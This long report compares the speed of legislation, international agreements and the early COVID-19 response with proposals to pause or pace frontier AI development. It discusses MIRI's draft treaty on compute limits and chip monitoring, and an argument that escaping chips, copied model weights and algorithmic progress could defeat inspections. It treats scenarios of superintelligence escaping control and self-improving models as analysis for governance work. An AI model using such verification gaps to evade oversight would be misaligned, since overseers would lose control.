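
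Existing agencies could also start work at once. The FBI already used wiretaps, and the PATRIOT Act let it use more. The CARES Act's small-business loans went through banks and a loan-guarantee programme that the Small Business Administration had run for decades. Applications opened a week after the law was signed.

Laws that grant money or broad powers need much less drafting than technical rules. The Treasury's first proposal in 2008 was three pages long. The final act was much longer, but it still let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument if that would help stabilise markets. Officials therefore did not have to return to Congress when they decided that buying shares in banks would work better than buying their mortgage assets. On 28 October, 25 days after the signing, they put $115 billion into eight banks.

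After Lehman's bankruptcy, Congress took 18 days to give the Treasury money for a rescue and 674 days to agree on new rules for banks. For the rules, it had to decide what banks could do, which agency would supervise them and who would pay when one failed. Each decision had well-organised opponents, and by then the panic had passed.

A visible disaster can also overcome opposition quickly. The House rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, and share prices fell about 7% that day. The House passed a revised version four days later. Sarbanes–Oxley had stalled in the Senate until 25 June 2002, when the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. The president signed the law 35 days later.

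The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, explains such moments using the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood coincide, an opportunity that can soon pass. The WorldCom scandal fits the theory well because it created the political mood for a bill that already existed.

### What happens after a law is signed

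Signing a bill completes the decision stage. Implementing the law can then take longer than the whole legislative process, especially if an agency has to write the detailed rules.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 shows how slowly an AI law might take effect. Congress passed it after a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline in May 2021, to require companies running essential services to report serious cyberattacks to the government. President Biden signed it 312 days after the attack. Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency three and a half years to specify which companies must report and which incidents count.

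The agency published a proposal in April 2024 that would have covered more than 316,000 organisations. Many companies objected that it was too broad, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. In June 2026, more than four years after the law was signed, Khan wrote that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Companies don't have to report under the law until the final rule takes effect. An AI law that required developers to report "dangerous acceleration" would face the same problem, and dangerous acceleration is harder to define than a cyberattack.

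Agencies are slow partly because the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires them to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final choice. A court can cancel a rule that skips these steps or lacks good reasons. In an emergency, an agency can put a rule into force first and take comments afterwards, as the Small Business Administration did with its pandemic loans. This works better for handing out money than for restricting companies, because companies have more reason to sue over restrictions.

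New duties also require staff. The best American example of fast hiring is the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created in November 2001 and ordered to put federal screeners in every commercial airport within a year. It hired more than 40,000 people and met the deadline, 434 days after the September 11 attacks. An AI agency would need far fewer people, but it could not train them in a few weeks, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it inspects.

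Khan argues that OpenAI's proposed federal law has the same weakness on a larger scale. It relies on evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not exist yet, and Khan expects them to take years to build. If Congress overrode state laws at the start, those laws would be gone before the federal rules worked. Khan suggests that the government could be ready to do assessments itself sooner than a new industry of private assessors could, because the country has so few frontier developers.

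Lawsuits over a law can last for years without suspending it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee auditors. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on removing the board's members but let the board continue. The parts of the act that required no new methods took effect quickly. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts within a month of the signing, whereas audits of internal financial controls did not begin until late 2004.

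### Whether a law could fit in a window of months

*Beyond Regulation*, a commentary on a report from the research institute RAND, calls waiting for federal legislation "a strategy designed to fail", because AI, unlike government, advances exponentially. Others expect Congress to act within days once there is a real emergency.

The first view is right about regulatory systems. The EU AI Act would have missed even the five-year window. Dodd–Frank took more than eighteen months to reach the president for signature, and regulators then still had to write most of its rules. SB 53 would fit within eighteen months, but its requirement that companies publish their safety plans does not stop a training run.

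Congress can pass a short law that gives an existing agency money or power within weeks. If half of a four-month window were left, a law passed as fast as the CARES Act would leave 46 days to carry out and check the halt, and one passed as slowly as the PATRIOT Act would leave 15. Such a law could name an official, limit the computing power used in a training run and fund inspectors. Courts would also be less likely to overturn the halt if Congress had authorised it. President Truman lost the steel case in 1952 largely because Congress had not authorised him to seize the mills.

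The second view depends on a disaster that everyone can see, and runaway AI progress might not cause one until it is too late to respond. The first sign would probably be faster progress in a company's internal data, rather than a public event like a bank failure or a building collapse.

Experience in 2026 supports this doubt. By 5 December, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Expert warnings and a moderately serious incident were not enough to get one passed in that time. The episode does not show how Congress would respond to a catastrophe, because an election took up much of the period and the breach did little lasting harm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that the government now build up its ability to regulate, but avoid heavy regulation until the need is clear.

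A quick halt would also raise the question of when training could resume. After Lehman's bankruptcy, the Treasury could invest in banks within weeks because decisions about regulating them could wait. But AI companies would press from the first day for permission to resume training, and Congress would have to keep the halt in place until somebody had written the conditions for lifting it. If those rules took as long as Dodd–Frank, the halt would have to last almost two years.

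## International agreement: from the Cuban Missile Crisis to proposals for pacing AI

A halt ordered by Congress would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Covering both would require the two governments to agree, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying. Rival states have occasionally reached agreements in under two weeks, but more often they have needed years.

### How fast rivals have agreed

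| Agreement | Start of the count | Days to agreement | Days until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba | President Kennedy learns of them, 16 October 1962 | 12 | 35 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Talks open in Moscow, 15 July 1963 | 10 | 87 |
| Convention on warning of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | 153 | 184 |
| Montreal Protocol | Scientists report the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | 853 | 1,326 |
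| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, 17 August 1965 | 1,049 | 1,661 |

The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers settled on a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The first Soviet missiles had reached the island about a month before American analysts identified them, so detection took more than twice as long as the crisis.

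The two sides improvised a way to verify that the missiles were leaving. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships and American aircraft counted them. But aircraft could not see everything, and American officials did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces had also brought nearly 100 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which were still in Cuba when the blockade ended.

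The test ban took ten days of talks in Moscow after almost five years of failure. Since 1958 the negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year while the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. Each side could already detect tests in the air, under water or in space from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

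Negotiators of an AI agreement could use the same shortcut and limit only what each side can already observe. That might include very large data centres, because their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible to satellites, but it would not include better training methods developed on a few chips.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed since 1957 and already inspected some reactors, but it did not finish its standard inspection agreement for the treaty until 1971. Its inspectors concentrated on sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme.

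Governments also agreed on the Chernobyl convention quickly because of the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published guidelines for reporting accidents a year earlier. Under the convention, governments only had to warn one another, which is much easier to accept than a limit on their own activities.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, but chemists had described the danger to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments had signed a framework convention two months before the report. Industry was also developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Few companies made these chemicals, so governments could check compliance mainly through reported production and trade figures. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

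Only the first two agreements would fit in a four-month window, and the count for the test ban leaves out the years of talks before it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would fit in a five-year window with less than six months to spare.

### What governments have agreed on AI

Governments began holding summits on advanced AI in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety policies. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later produced another voluntary declaration. The summits helped create a network of government testing institutes and a shared scientific report, but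 they set no binding limit on what anyone may train.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

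Senior executives were among the signatories of the open letter from AI lab employees, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By 2 August, the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a first-day count in which signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

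The modest request helps explain the wide support, since even people who doubted a slowdown would ever be necessary could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected especially to the passages on security measures and oversight, which he expects to be useless once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

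The main government action since then has been a series of talks between the United States and China. The letter did not start them, since Reuters had reported the plan for an AI dialogue a week earlier, on 21 July, according to Asia Times. The two governments announced the dialogue after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, together with a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They did not say which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

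In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how this will work. Joe Biden had reached a similar understanding with Xi about nuclear weapons two years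 earlier.

The announced terms would not slow AI development, but an incident channel could save time in an emergency by helping one country learn sooner about an incident in the other. During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington in full. The American and Soviet governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line between their capitals 235 days after the crisis ended, and the line opened ten weeks later. The American and Chinese governments took 66 days to go from the first report of a planned dialogue to agreeing on a channel, and they still have to make it work.

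### A first deal in weeks

A plan published in September 2026 is modeled on the Cuban Missile Crisis. In its scenario, the president suddenly becomes convinced that superintelligence could escape human control and calls the heads of the AI companies and the national security advisers to the White House. A small group then has to decide quickly with whatever tools exist.

The plan has three steps that could fit a short window, followed by an open-ended period of developing superintelligence safely, if people want it.

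| Step | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble | Two to four weeks | The US government decides what it wants, signs up American companies and makes a first deal with China |
| Interim deal | About three months | Both countries restrict their largest data centres and check with spies, satellites and inspectors |
| Durable deal | No fixed length | More countries join, Congress may take part, and technical methods of checking replace improvised ones |

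The interim deal would prevent the training of a model capable of recursive self-improvement in the few data centres large enough to train one, but it would not stop all AI development. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and let one another and the government check their compliance. The government would spend heavily on verification, much as it did on vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fewer than 100 people now work full time on verifying limits on frontier AI, and under the plan, that number is expected to grow at least a hundredfold.

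If noticing the danger and accepting it as real took half of a four-month window, reaching a deal in a scramble of two to four weeks would leave 32 to 46 days to implement and verify it. That is tight but possible if the two sides already know where the large data centres are. A working deal would also slow the progress that is closing the window, so the three months would be extra time.

The last step is harder. Intrusive nuclear inspections took much longer than three months to arrange. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1982 and signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. Negotiators of a durable AI deal would have more money and a more urgent reason to finish, but they would probably have to renew the interim deal several times, and companies or governments that wanted to resume training could refuse each time.

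### A draft treaty built on counting chips

MIRI has published a draft of a possible long-term agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely. People could keep using existing models.

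The draft limits the computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Countries would prohibit any run above 10^24 operations, and coalition officials would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times that much computation to train.

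To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022) anywhere else. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the upper limit, but only 18 days to reach the lower one. Small groups could therefore keep doing modest work without inspectors, but a forbidden run would take them too long to be practical.

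At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, so the coalition would need fewer inspectors. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because better algorithms let people train more capable models within the same limits.

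The emergency plan and the draft treaty need very different preparations:

| | Emergency plan | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No self-improving model from the largest data centres | No training run above 10^24 operations, and no research towards superintelligence |
| Checks | Intelligence services, satellites, inspectors | Inspectors at every large group of chips, later devices in the chips |
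| Needed in advance | A list of large data centres, inspection procedures, a draft charter for companies | Records of chip sales, monitored buildings, trained inspectors, laws against some research |
| Largest gap today | Leaders who want a deal | The same, plus devices that can withstand a state's attempts to cheat |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they describe a staged version that builds up to it. The emergency plan's author thinks most work on advanced monitoring devices can wait until after an interim deal, because governments would not trust unfamiliar equipment in the first weeks. He or she recommends that people now prepare things officials could use at once, such as satellite monitoring and rules for inspections. This is sensible advice for the first month, but if devices take years to develop, starting work on them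 only after the interim deal would delay the durable one.

### How restraint could become infeasible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett works at MIRI and helped to write its draft agreement, so the two works share many assumptions. The paper classes five of 15 developments as almost impossible for governments to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

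| Development | Effect on an agreement | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks | Inspectors cannot find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | A dangerous model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Governments must control its use as well as new training | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases that model | Anyone with a small group of chips can run it | Almost impossible |
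| States refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust one another | Yes |

Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find, but inspectors could still miss enough chips to train a frontier model. If there were ten million advanced chips and inspectors found 99% of them, they would miss 100,000. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000. Inspectors might miss chips because smugglers leave no sales records and governments may refuse to open military data centres.

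As algorithms improve, dangerous models can be trained on smaller groups of chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. MIRI's upper limit is 10^24 operations, and its lower limit, below which training is not monitored, is 10^22. At the slow rate, a model that now needs 10^24 operations could be trained without monitoring after about four years. At the fast rate this would take less than 14 months, so a limit set at the beginning of an eighteen-month window could be obsolete before the end. During runaway progress the fall could be faster still. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

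Once a dangerous model had been trained, the task would change completely. A company needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a copy. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive, and training produces many copies. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Even OpenAI at first overlooked a checkpoint when it shut down its own research model.

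Barnett says this includes any model that can automate much of AI research, even if it is otherwise harmless, because its owner could use it to develop something more dangerous. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before such a model existed. Nobody knows how close that point is, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track chip sales, fund monitoring devices, limit the spread of chip-making equipment and require companies to report on their models, all without slowing AI now.

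These measures would be useful only if governments later wanted restraint, and some have drawbacks. Limiting small buyers' chip purchases, another of Barnett's suggestions, would make those buyers depend on large cloud companies. The claim that no reliable signal will come beforehand is also hard to test. It is a stronger argument for preparing early than for halting early.

### Whether crude checks would be enough

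One objection is that frightened governments would accept checks they now find intolerable. The emergency plan depends on this, and Barnett partly agrees, since he considers governments' refusal of inspections reversible. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

The best crude way to verify compliance is to switch the chips off. Inspectors from a rival country could confirm that a data centre had no power without learning anything about the models in it, and satellites could detect heat between visits. Barnett treats this as a last resort, because it would also cut off everyone who relied on those chips to run existing models. Two frightened governments might still accept that disruption for a few weeks.

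Willing governments would still face the other problems in Barnett's table. A government that has lost track of its chips cannot show them to inspectors. Satellites cannot detect whether someone has copied a model, and an inspector at a large data centre will not find a better algorithm being tested in a small office. The Americans missed nearly 100 warheads in Cuba, but the deal survived because the Soviets kept control of the weapons and soon shipped them home. A copied model, by contrast, could stay hidden indefinitely and run on a few chips.

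Crude checks are therefore most convincing early, while dangerous work still needs large, visible data centres. They could support an interim deal before a self-improving model exists. Once one exists, the same checks would show only that the largest data centres were off.

### How long one side could pause

Competition between companies and countries resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Each may prefer everyone to slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Trump gave a similar reason in September, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

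A country with a lead can pause for a while without falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The emergency plan also puts Chinese models about six months behind, but estimates that catching up would take 10 to 14 months if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from and have less computing power. Bessent said in November that China's own chips were probably many years behind. These are rough judgments, and the theft of an American model could erase much of the lead at once.

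On these figures, the United States could pause alone throughout a four-month window and still be ahead at the end, but not throughout an eighteen-month one. If both countries paused, Scher and colleagues expect that developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps two years, which is longer than the eighteen-month window but shorter than the five-year one. Nearly every country with enough chips would have to join a longer pause.

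The American lead also complicates bargaining, because a freeze at current levels would keep American companies ahead. That gives China a reason to refuse or to ask for something in return, such as access to better chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department instead further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. Those controls help preserve the lead that would let the United States pause briefly without falling behind. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would give inspectors more factories to monitor.

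## The early COVID-19 response: institutional delay against exponential growth

In early 2020, every government faced the same fast-growing threat at almost the same time and had access to the same warnings from the World Health Organization (WHO). Taiwan acted on the day of the first report, while the United Kingdom ordered a lockdown 83 days later. Comparing these dates helps show how much of each country's delay came from its own institutions.

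### The first warnings

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO sent details to all its member states on 5 January (WHO, 2020). Chinese scientists had mapped the virus's genome by 2 January, but China did not publish it until ten days later, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute. By 13 January WHO had published a partner laboratory's method for detecting the virus.

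It took longer to establish that people were infecting one another. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call on 14 January. The same day, WHO told the public that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people, though it said limited transmission was possible. President Xi gave his first public instructions on 20 January, and the authorities sealed off Wuhan three days later. While Chinese leaders were deciding what to do, other governments lacked confirmation of the most important fact about the outbreak, that the virus was spreading from person to person.

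WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. The rules allowed no intermediate recommendation, and several members wanted more information before choosing. The committee recommended declaring one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Waiting for better information does serious harm in an epidemic that grows this fast. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* argues that when a disease spreads this quickly, there is effectively no time to learn about it before deciding.

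### Where five governments lost time

| Place | First confirmed case | First restriction or check | Main national measure | Days from 31 December to main measure | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 January | 31 December, checks on flights from Wuhan | 6 February, ban on visitors from mainland China | 37 | Little delay |
| South Korea | 20 January | 4 February, entry ban for travellers from Hubei, Wuhan's province | 23 February, highest alert level | 54 | Detection |
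| Italy | 31 January | 31 January, flights from China suspended | 9 March, lockdown | 69 | Detection, then decision |
| United States | 20 January | 2 February, entry ban for most foreigners arriving from China | 13 March, national emergency | 73 | Detection |
| United Kingdom | 31 January | 12 March, isolation for people with symptoms | 23 March, lockdown | 83 | Assessment and decision |

The main measures differ too much for a strict ranking, since Taiwan and South Korea did not need a national lockdown that spring. Taiwan had built an emergency command system after the 2003 SARS epidemic and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in all of 2020. South Korea did not detect a large cluster at a church in Daegu until 18 February, but then contained it with mass testing.

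Italian officials tested mainly people with links to China. On 20 February a doctor in the northern town of Codogno tested a severely ill man who had no such link, and it emerged that the virus had been spreading in the region for weeks. The government sealed off eleven towns within three days but took 18 days to lock down the whole country.

The United States lost most of February because few laboratories could test for the virus. Its political institutions moved quickly once the danger was obvious, as the passage of the CARES Act showed.

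British ministers responded slowly despite warnings and a neighbour's example. The UK's public inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" (Social Care Today, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of that month's emergency meetings, and government activity slowed during the school half-term holiday. The inquiry concluded that Britain's governments failed to appreciate how large and urgent the threat was (Ireland, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, 2025).

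Part of the British mistake was underestimating how fast cases were growing. On 16 March the government's scientific advisers thought cases might be doubling every five or six days. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) later estimated that confirmed cases had been growing by about 21% a day, or doubling every 3.6 days. At that rate cases would grow about 3.8-fold in a week, compared with about 2.4-fold at the advisers' rate.

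Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March, and it took effect almost immediately. Confirming that it worked took longer, because infected people take days to fall ill and get tested. Arnold and colleagues found that daily cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April, 10 to 14 days after the first full day of lockdown.

### What a week of delay cost

If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week and 25-fold in two. Several research groups have estimated how the timing of restrictions affected deaths by modeling the real epidemic and then rerunning the model with the restrictions moved to a different date.

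*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) used a detailed model of England, with separate regions, age groups, hospitals and care homes, and fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in blood donors. Arnold and colleagues distrusted models with so many assumptions about the disease. They simply estimated how fast confirmed cases grew in three periods (before the restrictions, under voluntary distancing and under lockdown), then moved the two changes in growth to earlier dates.

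| Study of England | Change in timing | Estimated first-wave deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | None | 48,600 | Not given |
| Knock and colleagues | One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Knock and colleagues | One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |
| Arnold and colleagues | None | 46,400 | 33,800 to 61,400 |
| Arnold and colleagues | One week earlier | 12,000 | 8,900 to 14,800 |
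| Arnold and colleagues | Two weeks earlier | 3,100 | 2,400 to 3,700 |

The simpler result, the 74% reduction that Arnold and colleagues found, follows almost directly from the growth rate. If cases grow 3.8-fold in a week, stopping the growth a week earlier leaves 1/3.8 of them, or 26%. The more detailed model gives a reduction of about half, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the method.

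Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that introducing the same measures a week earlier in the United States would have prevented about 57% of reported infections and 54% of deaths by 3 May. Their model combined reported cases in each county with data on people's movements. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, describes an estimate for Germany in which shifting the timing of distancing by five days changed total cases at least threefold.

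Earlier action could also have been milder. Arnold and colleagues estimated that starting a week earlier would have cut England's time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The inquiry said that voluntary steps before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Knock and colleagues estimated that extending restrictions by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, compared with 23,000 for starting them a week earlier.

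### How far to trust these estimates

The inquiry's best-known finding, that a lockdown a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England, came from the model by Knock and colleagues. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" the figure (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*). It also found that the modellers had assumed both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March started a week earlier, while the inquiry's summary mentioned only the lockdown. The inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*), but said that the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

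A deeper problem is that the models assume people would have behaved in the same way a week earlier. People changed their behaviour even without being ordered to. Arnon (2020) estimated that official restrictions explained only 9% of the fall in contacts between Americans from March to May, and fear and voluntary caution presumably explain much of the rest. Britain had reported 55 deaths by 16 March and 335 by 23 March, so people might have obeyed an earlier lockdown less willingly.

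This objection lowers the estimates, but not to zero. In Arnon's model, the 9% prevented a quarter of the deaths by the end of May, because a small reduction in contacts has a large effect on exponential growth. The restrictions also eliminated about three million jobs, and Arnon found that limits on businesses prevented fewer infections, at greater economic cost, than limits on individual behaviour.

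UnHerd (2025), a British opinion website, rejects the 23,000 figure, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. That average mostly reflects how strict the measures were in different countries, so it is weak evidence of what the same measures would have achieved a week sooner. The timing estimates could still be too high, but a week's delay during rapid growth almost certainly caused thousands of deaths in England.

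### Two test programmes

South Korea and the United States authorised their first COVID-19 tests on the same day, 4 February 2020, as Kim (2022) notes in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. South Korea was soon testing more than 15,000 people a day. At the end of February, most American laboratories were still waiting for a working test.

South Korea had learned from a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. One traveller visited three hospitals before anyone diagnosed him, and five patients caused 153 of the 186 cases. At first a single national agency did all the testing. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* describes how the government added 17 regional centres, then commercial laboratories and hospitals, but only after the outbreak had spread.

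The government then changed its medical device regulations so that officials could authorise unapproved tests in an emergency. They first used this power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika, so they were familiar with it by 2020. Spending on infectious diseases also rose from about $59 million to $137 million in 2016, according to *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes*.

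In January 2020 Korean officials called in about 20 biotechnology companies, shared what they knew about the virus and promised quick approval. A prototype was ready a week after the first meeting. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* reports that more than 100 laboratories then checked the kits against one another. Authorised kits were available six days after officials opened the emergency procedure (*Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*).

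The American test depended on one small laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the laboratory had two or three scientists and no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced staff and got about 13, some part-time. Another CDC laboratory, short of space, made both the chemicals for the kits and the synthetic viral material used to check them, though it normally kept the two separate to avoid contamination.

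The CDC began shipping kits on 5 February, before finishing quality control. Within days, several state laboratories reported positive signals in samples that contained no virus. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) traced the fault to synthetic viral material that had contaminated one component of the kits, and to a design flaw in a second component that made its ingredients react with each other.

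Only the CDC's own laboratory could test patients until state laboratories could verify the CDC's test kits, and the CDC did not release a working kit until late February. Other laboratories had developed tests, but the emergency rules required each to get federal authorisation before using its test, and regulators did not relax this requirement until 29 February. If undetected infections doubled every three days, they would have grown 128-fold during a three-week delay.

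Some European laboratories also received contaminated materials, which delayed testing in several countries. But *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports that 38 laboratories in 24 countries could already test by 29 January. A fault in one supplier's product did less damage in Europe because other laboratories could keep testing.

### Vaccines designed in days

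Moderna, an American biotechnology company, finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that causes cells to make one of the virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States authorised both that month.

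The vaccine design took days because other scientists had spent years solving the hard problems. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it would not provoke a harmful immune reaction. By 2017 researchers working on MERS had worked out how to keep a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Scientists facing an unfamiliar kind of virus would have had no such design to adapt.

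Money and planning then saved months. Companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and build factories only after a vaccine has succeeded. In 2020 they overlapped the stages and manufactured millions of doses that they would have had to discard if the trials had failed. Governments accepted much of the financial risk, and regulators examined data as it arrived.

But nobody could speed up the body's response to a vaccine. Volunteers in Pfizer's trial needed two doses three weeks apart, and US regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second, so those two steps alone took nearly three months. Researchers also had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease naturally. Pfizer's final analysis covered 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group.

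Vaccine development took eleven months from genome to authorisation, which would fit in an eighteen-month window but not a four-month one. South Korea's emergency law covered tests but not vaccines, so its regulators took longer over vaccines than American ones did. Kim attributes the difference between the laws to the events that preceded them. The American law followed the anthrax attacks of 2001, when officials mainly wanted to distribute medicines quickly, and the Korean law followed an outbreak that testing and isolation had ended.

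### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) compares the pandemic with a scenario in which AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. A slower change should let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argues that governments had all three opportunities before COVID-19 and that most did not use them. Western countries had at least a month to build up testing and protective equipment while the epidemic spread in China, but in March people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

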